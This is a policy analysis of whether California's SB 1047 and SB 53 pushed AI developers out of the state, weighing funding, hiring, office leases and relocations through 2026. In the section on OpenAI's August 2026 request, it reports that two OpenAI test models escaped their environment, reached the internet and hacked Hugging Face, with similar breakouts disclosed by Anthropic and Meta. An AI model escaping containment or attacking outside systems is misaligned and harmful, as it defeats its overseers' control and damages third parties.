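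That mechanism would have been weaker in California. An AI company in San Francisco sells across the United States from its first day, and its rival in New York wants Californian customers just as much. GDPR also applied to nearly every company that handled personal data, including developers of apps that earned almost nothing, while SB 1047 would have exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training. Jia and colleagues measured only GDPR's first months, when investors were least sure how regulators would behave. SB 1047 would most likely have resembled GDPR in creating that kind of uncertainty. A venture investor who could not tell in 2025 how the Attorney General would read "reasonable care" might have waited before funding a new frontier laboratory, especially one in California.

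Rules that apply only in certain places have a stronger effect on where companies locate. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) found that counties with dirty air, where the US Clean Air Act set stricter rules for factories, lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to cleaner counties between 1972 and 1987. A manufacturer could avoid the stricter rules by building elsewhere and still sell to the same customers. On the narrow reading, SB 1047's training duties would have worked in a similar way, but its release duties would not. If a court had adopted Andreessen Horowitz's interpretation, the Clean Air Act would have been a better guide to the bill's effects than the privacy act.

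### Why founders might have chosen differently

M is close to zero for a new company, so the prediction that start-ups would form elsewhere was more plausible than the prediction that OpenAI or Google would leave.

But the bill would have applied to only a handful of start-ups. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi called the idea that many would leave "obvious nonsense" for this reason and offered to bet against it. The bill could have harmed the others only through the models they build on, and moving would have avoided that harm only if a developer's license excluded Californian companies, as Meta's excluded European ones.

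The main concern was the few founders who planned to train a covered model themselves. Their compliance cost would have been nearly the same as a large company's, but they had much less money to cover it. Six million dollars a year is negligible for Google, but for a start-up that has raised $150 million and plans to spend $100 million of it on one training run, it is 12 percent of what remains. Such a founder could also have cared a great deal about F, since the company would be choosing a home for the next decade and moving later would cost much more.

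These same founders depended most on the Bay Area. People who start frontier labs have usually worked at one, and they recruit their first employees from their former colleagues. They can do this because California doesn't enforce non-competes. A founder in Austin who tried to hire 30 experienced researchers in 2024 would have had to persuade most of them to move, while competing with San Francisco companies that didn't need them to.

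It is uncertain which of these pressures would have been stronger, and the outcome would have been hard to see. Newspapers report it when an established company moves its head office, but no record shows California's loss when a founder who would have chosen San Francisco chooses New York.

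## What AI companies did after the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 fifteen months before its penalties and first audits would have started, so nobody could see whether it would have driven AI companies out of California. The closest test is SB 53, a weaker law he signed exactly a year after the veto.

What companies did between the veto and the next law is also some evidence about these claims. The legislature had shown it was willing to pass a strict bill, and Wiener had promised to return to the subject, so a developer that feared such a law had time to leave before the next one.

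### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom did not mention companies, founders or engineers leaving California in his veto message. He credited the state's lead in AI to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, all of which a company would have more trouble finding elsewhere.

Newsom objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

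In his veto message, Governor Newsom came closest to the opponents' economic argument when he referred to "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". That concern is about how much innovation happens, and it would apply equally if every company stayed in California. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. If he had expected state rules to drive companies out, he would have had good reason to omit that sentence.

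A veto message need not list everything that influenced the decision. At a Salesforce conference on 17 September 2024, Newsom had spoken about the bill's possible chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. Senator Scott Wiener was also suspicious of the stated reasons. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend it. The relocation claim may have influenced Newsom privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

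After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", under which companies design their own safeguards and disclose enough for outsiders to check them. Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, to follow the group's recommendations.

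### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tunes one above lower thresholds | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | In place before training, and good enough to meet a standard of reasonable care | Published, followed and reviewed yearly, but the company decides what it contains |
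| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Unreasonably risky releases | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for safety risks |
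| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Damages for harm | The Attorney General could seek them | None added |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to explain how they identify catastrophic risks, what they do about them, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. It sets no minimum standard for these practices, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises complies with the law. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

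SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation was ten times SB 53's for a model with $100 million in training compute, and a hundred times SB 53's for a model with $1 billion. SB 53 is harsher in one respect, because its penalty applies to a missing document or a false statement even if nobody was in danger, while SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for violations that caused or threatened harm.

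The biggest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is liability. SB 1047 put no cap on the damages that the Attorney General could seek, while a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *What They Are Saying*, said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Much of the opposition to SB 1047, including Encina's forecast that a large part of the industry would close or leave, was based on fear of liability.

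SB 53 also dropped most of the burden that SB 1047 would have placed on founders who planned to train a very large model before they had much revenue, the group with the best reason to start a company outside California. SB 1047 would have given these founders nearly the same duties as Google. SB 53 requires them to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. The $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

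The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which reviewed the final text, described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It listed changes Wiener made in 2025 to answer opponents. He dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

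SB 53 is a lighter law than SB 1047, so it is a limited test of the relocation claim. If companies had left over SB 53, opponents would have had strong evidence that SB 1047 would have been worse. The fact that companies stayed is much weaker evidence that they would have stayed under SB 1047, although it does count against the broader claim that any state AI safety law would send companies elsewhere.

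### Who opposed SB 53, and what they predicted

Anthropic supported SB 53, according to the committee. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless Wiener amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0.

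OpenAI did not support SB 53 either. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had already made safety commitments to the federal government or under Europe's code of practice. It was objecting to duplicate rules, whereas its 2024 letter had predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed the provisions that let the state accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own, and Meta called the law a positive step.

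The relocation claim was much less prominent in 2025 than in the summer of 2024. No covered developer appears to have predicted that SB 53 would drive companies out of California. Opponents of state regulation talked more about competitiveness and the constitution.

In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce started a statewide campaign called "Keep California Leading the AI Race". In its announcement, the Chamber warned against "uneven, only-in-California regulations" that would make it harder to compete (CalChamber, 2025). As in its alert on SB 1047, it warned that the state could lose its lead but did not predict that particular companies would leave.

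A coalition led by CCIA (2025) came closer to the earlier claim about SB 1047 in a letter asking Newsom to veto a different bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children. The coalition estimated that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade if it missed out on AI's main effects on growth.

The letter got those figures by multiplying forecasts of how much AI will add to economic output, which range from about 1 to 15 percent, by the about $266 billion California collects in taxes each year. The result is roughly everything that AI might add to the state's revenue. To lose all of it, California would have to get no economic benefit from AI, even from hospitals and film studios that buy AI tools from companies in other states. Neither a rule about children's chatbots nor the departure of every AI developer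 could plausibly cause that.

Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional case against some state AI bills. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should regulate only harmful uses of AI within their borders. Its examples of state bills that raised constitutional concerns included proposals in California and New York. Ramaswamy had already made the constitutional argument in the firm's 2024 letter.

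Some opponents of the bill moved into electoral politics. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Meta set up its own fund for California state elections the same month. Companies that expect to stay in a state have more reason to spend money on its elections, though a company planning to leave might also do so if it wanted to keep selling there.

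### What developers did once SB 53 was in force

The largest developers complied with SB 53, at least on paper. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, before the law's requirements took effect, and its main competitors had also published safety frameworks. Many had done so voluntarily before the law existed, and according to SB 53, the practice was already standard among major developers. For these companies, the law mostly made voluntary commitments enforceable by the Attorney General.

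In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the group had misread the framework. A developer that moved to Texas but kept selling in California would still have been open to such disputes under SB 53.

No large developer is known to have moved its headquarters or research staff out of California because of SB 53. But the law has been in force for less than a year, and moving a research team takes time to plan. Founders who avoided the state would not have had to announce it.

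On 21 August 2026, OpenAI published a request for California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. The request came two years to the day after OpenAI's letter predicting that SB 1047 would make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state.

The request followed an accident in late July, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it voluntarily.

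The wording of SB 53 helps explain the gap. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is defined as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. To satisfy the bill's opponents, Wiener amended it in 2025 to count several kinds of incident only if they caused harm. That change probably made incidents like this one easier to leave out.

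OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

Some of this resembles what OpenAI had opposed. SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity protections before training began. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face would have met that condition, but the definition did not require anyone to have been hurt.

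The request does not show that OpenAI would have accepted SB 1047. It did not ask for outside audits, a ban on risky releases or liability for damage. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and the new duties would have applied to its competitors too. Still, a company based in San Francisco would have been unlikely to ask for more safety rules if it expected them to drive engineers out of California. Either OpenAI had changed its mind about the effect of such rules within two years, or it had never held the prediction very firmly.

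### More rules in California

Newsom signed two AI auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), described them as a state-recognized framework for auditing AI, including independent organizations that verify AI systems. California was the third state to adopt such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

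AB 1405 seems to concern auditors more than developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier version of the bill, under which auditors would have to enroll with the state, pay a fee and follow accepted industry standards from January 2027. The rules would apply to audits that another state law required. SB 53 does not require any, so that version would not have forced OpenAI or Google to hire an auditor for their safety frameworks. It would have made it easier for a later legislature to add that requirement.

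Newsom signed several other AI bills in the same session. One stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Another, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits for companion chatbot companies and lets families sue over harm to a child.

Some opponents of SB 1047 had feared that one AI law would lead to more, and they can fairly point to the rules on auditing, employment and chatbots that California added within a year of SB 53. SB 53 itself may also become broader. Ziosi and colleagues argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California will need more information about serious incidents and will need to prepare for AI that automates its own development. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions.

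That fear was a reason to leave before the rules accumulated, but the large developers stayed. They may have expected to win concessions, as they did over SB 53, or to persuade the federal government to override the states. WilmerHale noted that while Newsom was deciding on the September bills, leading AI executives met President Trump in Washington to endorse industry self-regulation.

### Similar laws in New York and Illinois

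In 2024 a company that wanted to avoid a state safety law for frontier models could have moved to any other state, because none had one. By the end of 2026 New York and Illinois had also passed such laws.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The bill the legislature had passed that June was stricter than SB 53 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than SB 53's and the same as SB 1047's.

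Illinois went further with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that legislators modeled it on the California and New York laws, and that Pritzker criticized Congress and the president for not passing something similar. The law also requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener's office called it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors in a press release, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

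Illinois enacted an audit requirement that opponents had fought in SB 1047 and that Wiener had dropped from SB 53. This doesn't test whether such a requirement would drive the leading developers out of Illinois, because they do not have their headquarters there. But it matters to a California company deciding whether to move, because a company that sells its models in Illinois will probably need an auditor whether it is based in San Francisco or Austin.

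*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, compared the three laws and found that all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The institute is generally skeptical of regulation, so its support suggests that laws of this kind have become fairly uncontroversial, at least compared with SB 1047.

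CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules, noted that governments still disagree on definitions and on which developers to cover. These differences can raise costs for a company that operates everywhere, which is why the industry wants a single federal law. But a company cannot avoid the differences by relocating.

The three laws reduced what a company could gain by moving to another state. California, New York and Illinois have about 72 million people, more than a fifth of the country's population. A developer that moved to Texas to escape SB 53 but kept its customers would still have had to prepare a safety framework and report incidents for New York and Illinois, and hire auditors for Illinois. Complying with California's law would then have cost little extra. Giving up the customers in all three states would have cost far more than complying.

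The laws also came partly from a coordinated effort. In the release from Wiener's office, he, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly asked AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Companies looking for a more lenient state had to consider whether its legislators would soon copy those in the other states.

### Companies and people that did leave, or threatened to

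Several well-known technology companies and investors left California or considered leaving after SB 1047 was introduced. They cited taxes, crime, school policy and corporate control, but none cited AI safety regulation.

Stated reasons for a move may not be the real ones. An executive who moves to cut taxes may prefer to talk about values, and a company that objects to regulation may keep quiet to avoid offending the regulator. Moves also usually have several causes, and the announced one may just be the most recent. In this case, though, the bias probably ran toward blaming AI laws, because opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 were looking for examples, and a company that left because of an AI law would have given them their best argument.

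**X and SpaceX.** On 16 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, Elon Musk announced that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters to Texas, but did not mention the bill. He called California's new school law on gender identity the final straw and also complained about crime. About six weeks later he endorsed SB 1047, though he described the decision as a tough call.

Musk had been moving to Texas for years. He had moved there himself by the end of 2020, after a public fight with a California county over the pandemic closure of Tesla's factory, and Tesla moved its headquarters there in 2021. SpaceX's main launch site for its largest rocket was already in South Texas. The school law may have had more effect on the timing than on the choice of Texas.

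X's move also shows that a change of headquarters can have little effect on staff. X moved its official address to Bastrop, near Austin, and closed its San Francisco office, but it moved that office's employees to San Jose and Palo Alto, less than an hour's drive away. California lost a headquarters but far fewer engineers than that might suggest.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the closest example of a covered developer moving toward Texas. It started in the Bay Area and put its main office in Palo Alto, but built its largest data center in Memphis, Tennessee. It merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX, which is headquartered in Texas, bought the combined company in February 2026. The Palo Alto office remained.

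Musk explained the purchase by arguing that AI would need so much electricity that computing would have to move into space, where SpaceX could launch it. He did not cite California's laws in that explanation. The purchase also would not have freed xAI from SB 53, which applies to companies based on the models they train and counts their affiliates' revenue. If anything, it would have put xAI further above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

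xAI's response to a Californian AI law that it did object to was a lawsuit. At the end of December 2025 it challenged AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, in federal court. It argued among other things that the law would expose trade secrets. That dispute was about transparency and intellectual property, not catastrophic risk, but the choice is informative: a company with a Texan owner and a founder famous for leaving the state went to court over the law.

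**OpenAI.** The most serious report of a possible departure by a leading AI developer concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI and wanted to give its for-profit arm a more conventional form to raise money from investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan because the nonprofit's assets were charitable. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI denied that it was planning to leave.

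The dispute ended on 28 October 2025, when California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced that he would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring. In return, the company made commitments on safety and on its nonprofit's control, and promised to stay in California. Sam Altman wrote the same day that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

SB 53 had become law a month earlier but did not come up in the reported discussions. The negotiations also covered safety, because Bonta wanted the nonprofit to keep its power over safety decisions. So the threat, if there was one, was partly about a regulator's influence over OpenAI's safety policies, but it arose from charity law and would have existed without any AI legislation.

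Leaving might not have helped OpenAI much. Bonta's authority came from the charitable assets that the nonprofit had built up in California, and it isn't clear that moving the headquarters would have released them. The episode fits Dario Amodei's description, the year before, of talk about moving as "negotiating leverage", and it shows that state officials take such talk seriously enough to ask for a written promise. That promise has some value to California, but it weakens any threat OpenAI might make to leave over a future bill.

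Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that made the longest case that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California, announced in July 2025 that it would change its state of incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. It encouraged start-ups to consider leaving Delaware too. The executives who signed the announcement, including Ramaswamy, blamed the unpredictability of Delaware's courts in disputes between companies and their shareholders. The firm kept its California offices, and California's AI bills had nothing to do with the decision.

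The clearest case of Californian policy causing people in technology to move was Proposition 40, a proposed one-time tax of 5 percent on billionaires' wealth. A healthcare workers' union put it on the ballot for November 2026. The tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so anyone who wanted to avoid it had to leave before knowing whether it would pass.

Several wealthy tech founders and investors left California, or appeared to. According to news reports from December 2025 and January 2026, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had moved some of their business entities out of the state. Peter Thiel's investment firm opened an office in Miami at the end of December, and David Sacks, another investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, moved to Texas. Not all of them gave public reasons, and people this rich often own homes in several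 states and had other reasons to be in Florida or Texas. But the timing makes the tax the most likely cause in at least some cases.

Opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax argued that it would drive the wealthy out (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*), and Newsom opposed it from early on. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Its opponents included some of Silicon Valley's richest executives (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The tax's sponsor, the union SEIU-UHW, promised to try again in 2028 if the legislature did not find another way to fund healthcare. Voters also passed Proposition 42, a rival measure backed by billionaires that will make a future wealth tax much harder to enact (Yu, Hwang and Kuang 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new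 protections*).

This episode had nothing to do with AI safety, but it helps in judging the relocation claim because it shows when a policy does make people move. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, which implies taxable fortunes of about $2 trillion. Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, more than 800 times the $6 million a year that complying with SB 1047 might have cost a developer spending $100 million on a training run.

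A billionaire could also have avoided the whole tax by becoming a resident of another state in time, but a developer that moved would still have had most of its duties under SB 1047 unless it stopped selling to Californians. Moving is easier for a billionaire, who needs to bring only a few assistants. Google's headquarters stayed in Mountain View after its founders rearranged their affairs, and its researchers had no reason to follow them to Miami.

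## Where AI companies, staff and investment were located from 2024 to 2026

Industry-wide figures are a better guide to what the AI industry did than the billionaires who left California over the proposed wealth tax. If founders, investors and employers had acted on a fear of strict safety laws, as the relocation claim implies, California's share of AI funding, hiring and office leasing would have fallen when such a law became more likely. Its share is more informative than its totals because the AI boom raised totals almost everywhere.

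Trends in where AI companies, staff and investment were located could have changed after any of four dates: SB 1047's passage in August 2024, its veto a month later, SB 53's signing in September 2025 and its entry into force in January 2026. Companies usually need more than a month to raise money or sign a lease, so quarterly and annual figures cannot separate the effect of SB 1047's passage from that of its veto. SB 53 gives a cleaner comparison, although its requirements are weaker than SB 1047's.

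### Venture funding

California companies raised $191.2 billion in venture capital in 2025, about 60 percent of the national total, according to NVCA's yearbook (2026). Texas ranked fourth among the states with $12.8 billion. California's share then rose to over 75 percent in SB 53's first year in force. Companies in the state had raised about $366 billion by the summer of 2026, more than three times as much as companies in the other 49 states combined, according to PitchBook data in Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026).

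The Bay Area took about 41 percent of US start-up funding in 2023, before the bill, according to Crunchbase figures in Lifeboat Foundation's *SF Bay Area Share Of Startup Funding Hits A Multiyear High* (2023). In the second quarter of 2026 it took 69 percent ($98.6 billion of $143.8 billion), according to regional figures in PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). Crunchbase and PitchBook count deals differently, so the size of the increase is approximate.

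California received $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, over 75 percent of the US total, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Colorado was next with $19 billion, and Texas had $5 billion. Stanford's AI figure is larger than NVCA's figure for all venture capital in California, probably because Stanford's data provider counts some private investment that NVCA leaves out. The Bay Area received 60 percent of global AI funding in 2025, according to Crunchbase data in The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026).

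A few very large rounds account for much of this. In 2025 OpenAI, CoreWeave, xAI, Anthropic and Databricks together raised nearly $60 billion. Excluding that money, and assuming all of it went to California, the state still received about half of the rest. Its actual share of the rest is a little higher because CoreWeave is in New Jersey.

In 2026 investment totals depended much more heavily on single companies. Five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter, nearly three quarters of all the money invested, according to the first-quarter edition of PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). In the second quarter Anthropic alone raised $65 billion, including $15 billion that investors had promised earlier. Without that round, the Bay Area's share for the quarter drops from 69 percent to 43 percent, close to its share in 2023.

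US venture funding fell 40 percent in the third quarter while Seattle-area companies raised $3.5 billion, the most in at least a decade, according to *Rocket fuel* (Bishop, 2026). Seattle's share of the national total rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent. Bishop attributed the Seattle record to big rounds for three companies: Stoke Space, which builds rockets; Temporal, which makes software; and Helion, which works on fusion power. The national fall, about $58 billion, was smaller than Anthropic's round in the previous quarter. An opponent of SB 53 could easily misread Seattle's larger share as money leaving California.

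Venture totals also credit investment to the state where a company has its headquarters, even if it spends the money elsewhere. A laboratory in San Francisco may use most of a funding round to rent computers in Texas. NVCA estimated that about 30 percent of AI venture capital in 2025 was "circular", meaning that large cloud companies invested in AI developers that buy computing from them. Some of the money credited to California therefore went back to companies in Washington State.

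### The number of start-ups

Counting deals gives a two-person start-up the same weight as Anthropic, so it is a better measure of where founders choose to work than counting dollars. The Bay Area had 22 percent of US venture deals in the first three quarters of 2025, its second-highest share in a decade, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026 it had 761 of 3,653 deals, or 21 percent. These figures cover all start-ups, but AI companies made up more than two fifths of the deals.

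The evidence that comes closest to supporting the opponents' prediction is that AI start-ups have spread out. The bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites a review by the consultancy BCG, which found that more than 70 percent of North American AI venture funding goes to the Bay Area, but that AI start-ups have become more evenly distributed across the country. Some founders who would once have moved to San Francisco may no longer do so.

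SB 1047 is an unlikely cause. Coding tools and rented models have made it much cheaper to start an AI company anywhere, and such companies would have had no duties under the bill. Early-stage investment has also always been less geographically concentrated than late-stage investment. In the second-quarter *Venture Monitor*, the Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston together received about 60 percent of the money at the earliest stage and about 97 percent at the latest stage.

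*As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reports that emerging managers, investors raising their first few funds, had more fund closings in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years. The article presents New York as a refuge from a San Francisco dominated by AI, not from Californian regulation. Investors' locations also do little to limit where they invest. According to NVCA, Californian investors put money into 51 "states" in 2025, evidently including the District of Columbia, up from 40 in 2007. If many founders had moved to Texas, Californian investors could still have funded them.

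### The leading companies

In the two 2024 counts, 32 and 35 of the 50 leading AI companies were in California, so a later count would have to change by more than three to mean much.

PitchBook and NVCA's list of some of the most valuable private companies gives a narrower check for mid-2026. It classifies 13 of the 15 companies as AI businesses, and 11 of those 13 have their headquarters in California. The other two, Ramp and Polymarket, are in New York. PitchBook applies the AI label broadly, even to the payments company Stripe, but the list still shows that the largest companies had not left California.

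The companies that matter most to the relocation claim are those whose models would probably exceed SB 1047's thresholds. Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so the list below is a judgment about which companies have the money and computing power to exceed them.

| Developer | Headquarters in late 2026 | Main research sites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco, with smaller groups elsewhere, including London |
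| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco, with smaller groups elsewhere, including London and New York |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Mountain View and London |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Menlo Park, New York, Paris and London |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, in Starbase, Texas | Palo Alto, California |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Redmond, Mountain View and London |
| Amazon | Seattle, Washington | Seattle and the San Francisco Bay Area |

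The first five were also the most likely candidates in 2024. Since then, only xAI's headquarters has moved to another state, through its sale to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon do AI research in California. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek may also have passed the compute threshold, but they were never in California, so they could not leave.

Counting AI companies by headquarters can mislead. In 2026 SpaceX also announced a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a coding tool. A list of AI companies by their parent company's address would now move both xAI and Cursor to Texas, even though most of their engineers would still work in the same places. A headquarters count would also miss the shift if a company kept its headquarters in San Francisco but did all its new hiring in Austin.

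New laboratories are a better test of the prediction about founders, though there are few of them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco and announced it in February 2025. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in New York. It is not publicly known whether any of the three has trained a model above the thresholds. But their founders planned to build advanced models and raised the money to do so, so they are the kind of founders the bill might have deterred.

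### Job postings

A company can move its hiring elsewhere without moving its headquarters, and job advertisements are one way to track this. Stanford's AI Index uses data from Lightcast, which collects online job postings and identifies those that list AI skills.

California had 15.7 percent of US AI job postings in 2024, Texas 8.8 percent and New York 5.8 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). In 2025, California's share rose to 17.2 percent and New York's to 6.6 percent, while Texas's fell to 8.1 percent, according to the next year's edition. The number of AI postings grew by 65 percent in California, 39 percent in Texas and 74 percent in New York.

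These comparisons use figures from two editions of the index, and Lightcast revises its past figures. For example, the 2025 edition reported that 9.3 percent of the information sector's postings in 2024 required AI skills, but the 2026 edition put the same figure at 7.8 percent. California's gain of 1.5 points may therefore be partly due to revisions. The 2026 edition also gives the state's 2025 share as 17.9 percent in one sentence but 17.2 percent in its charts, which matches the counts of postings.

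California's share of US AI job postings has fallen since 2012, when it was more than 25 percent. The share was falling between 2020 and 2023, before SB 1047 was introduced, and began to rise again in 2024, the year of the bill. The data can't rule out that it would have risen faster without the threat of regulation.

Job postings are also too broad a measure to show whether one frontier developer left. They cover every employer that wants AI skills, including banks and hospitals, and California had 170,881 such postings in 2025. If a frontier developer had moved a thousand jobs to Austin and advertised each of them there, California would have lost about 0.6 percent of its postings.

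### Office space in San Francisco

Leases are more useful evidence than predictions in letters because companies pay for them, often for many years. The Real Deal (2024), a property trade publication, reported that AI companies in San Francisco had leased 4.3 million square feet between 2017 and the end of August 2024, when SB 1047 was passing. OpenAI accounted for 626,600 square feet and Anthropic for 247,735.

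AI companies' leasing in San Francisco then accelerated. They had leased more than 1 million square feet in 2024 before the year was over, according to the property firm JLL, quoted in Commercial Property Executive's *How AI Firms Are Reviving Office Space Demand*. In 2025 they leased 2.5 million, a quarter of all the office space leased in the city, according to figures from another property firm, CBRE, in GlobeSt (2025). In 2026, with SB 53 in effect, they had leased another 2.4 million by August, according to JLL figures in CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco Office Inventory* (2026).

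OpenAI and Anthropic each leased roughly 1 million square feet in San Francisco in the two years to August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had leased about a quarter as much there by August 2024. That same month, OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

The office space AI companies occupied in San Francisco rose from about 7 million square feet in December 2025 to 8.5 million in August 2026. The square footage is safer to compare than the percentages reported with it, which don't all use the same base. The Real Deal (2025) reported that CBRE's December figure was 12 percent of occupied space. JLL's 7 million in March 2026 was about 7 percent of all office space, including empty buildings, according to The Real Deal's *SF AI Office Boom Meets Immigration Labor Warning* (2026). JLL's 8.5 million in August was 10 percent, which implies a smaller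 total stock than its March figure did.

Factors other than confidence in California explain some of this growth. The pandemic left more than a third of the city's offices empty, so tenants had plenty of choice. JLL counted 413 AI tenants in August 2026, up from 23 in 2022, and some of the increase probably comes from companies that now describe themselves as AI businesses. A company that moved to San Francisco from Palo Alto would also raise the city's total without adding to the state's.

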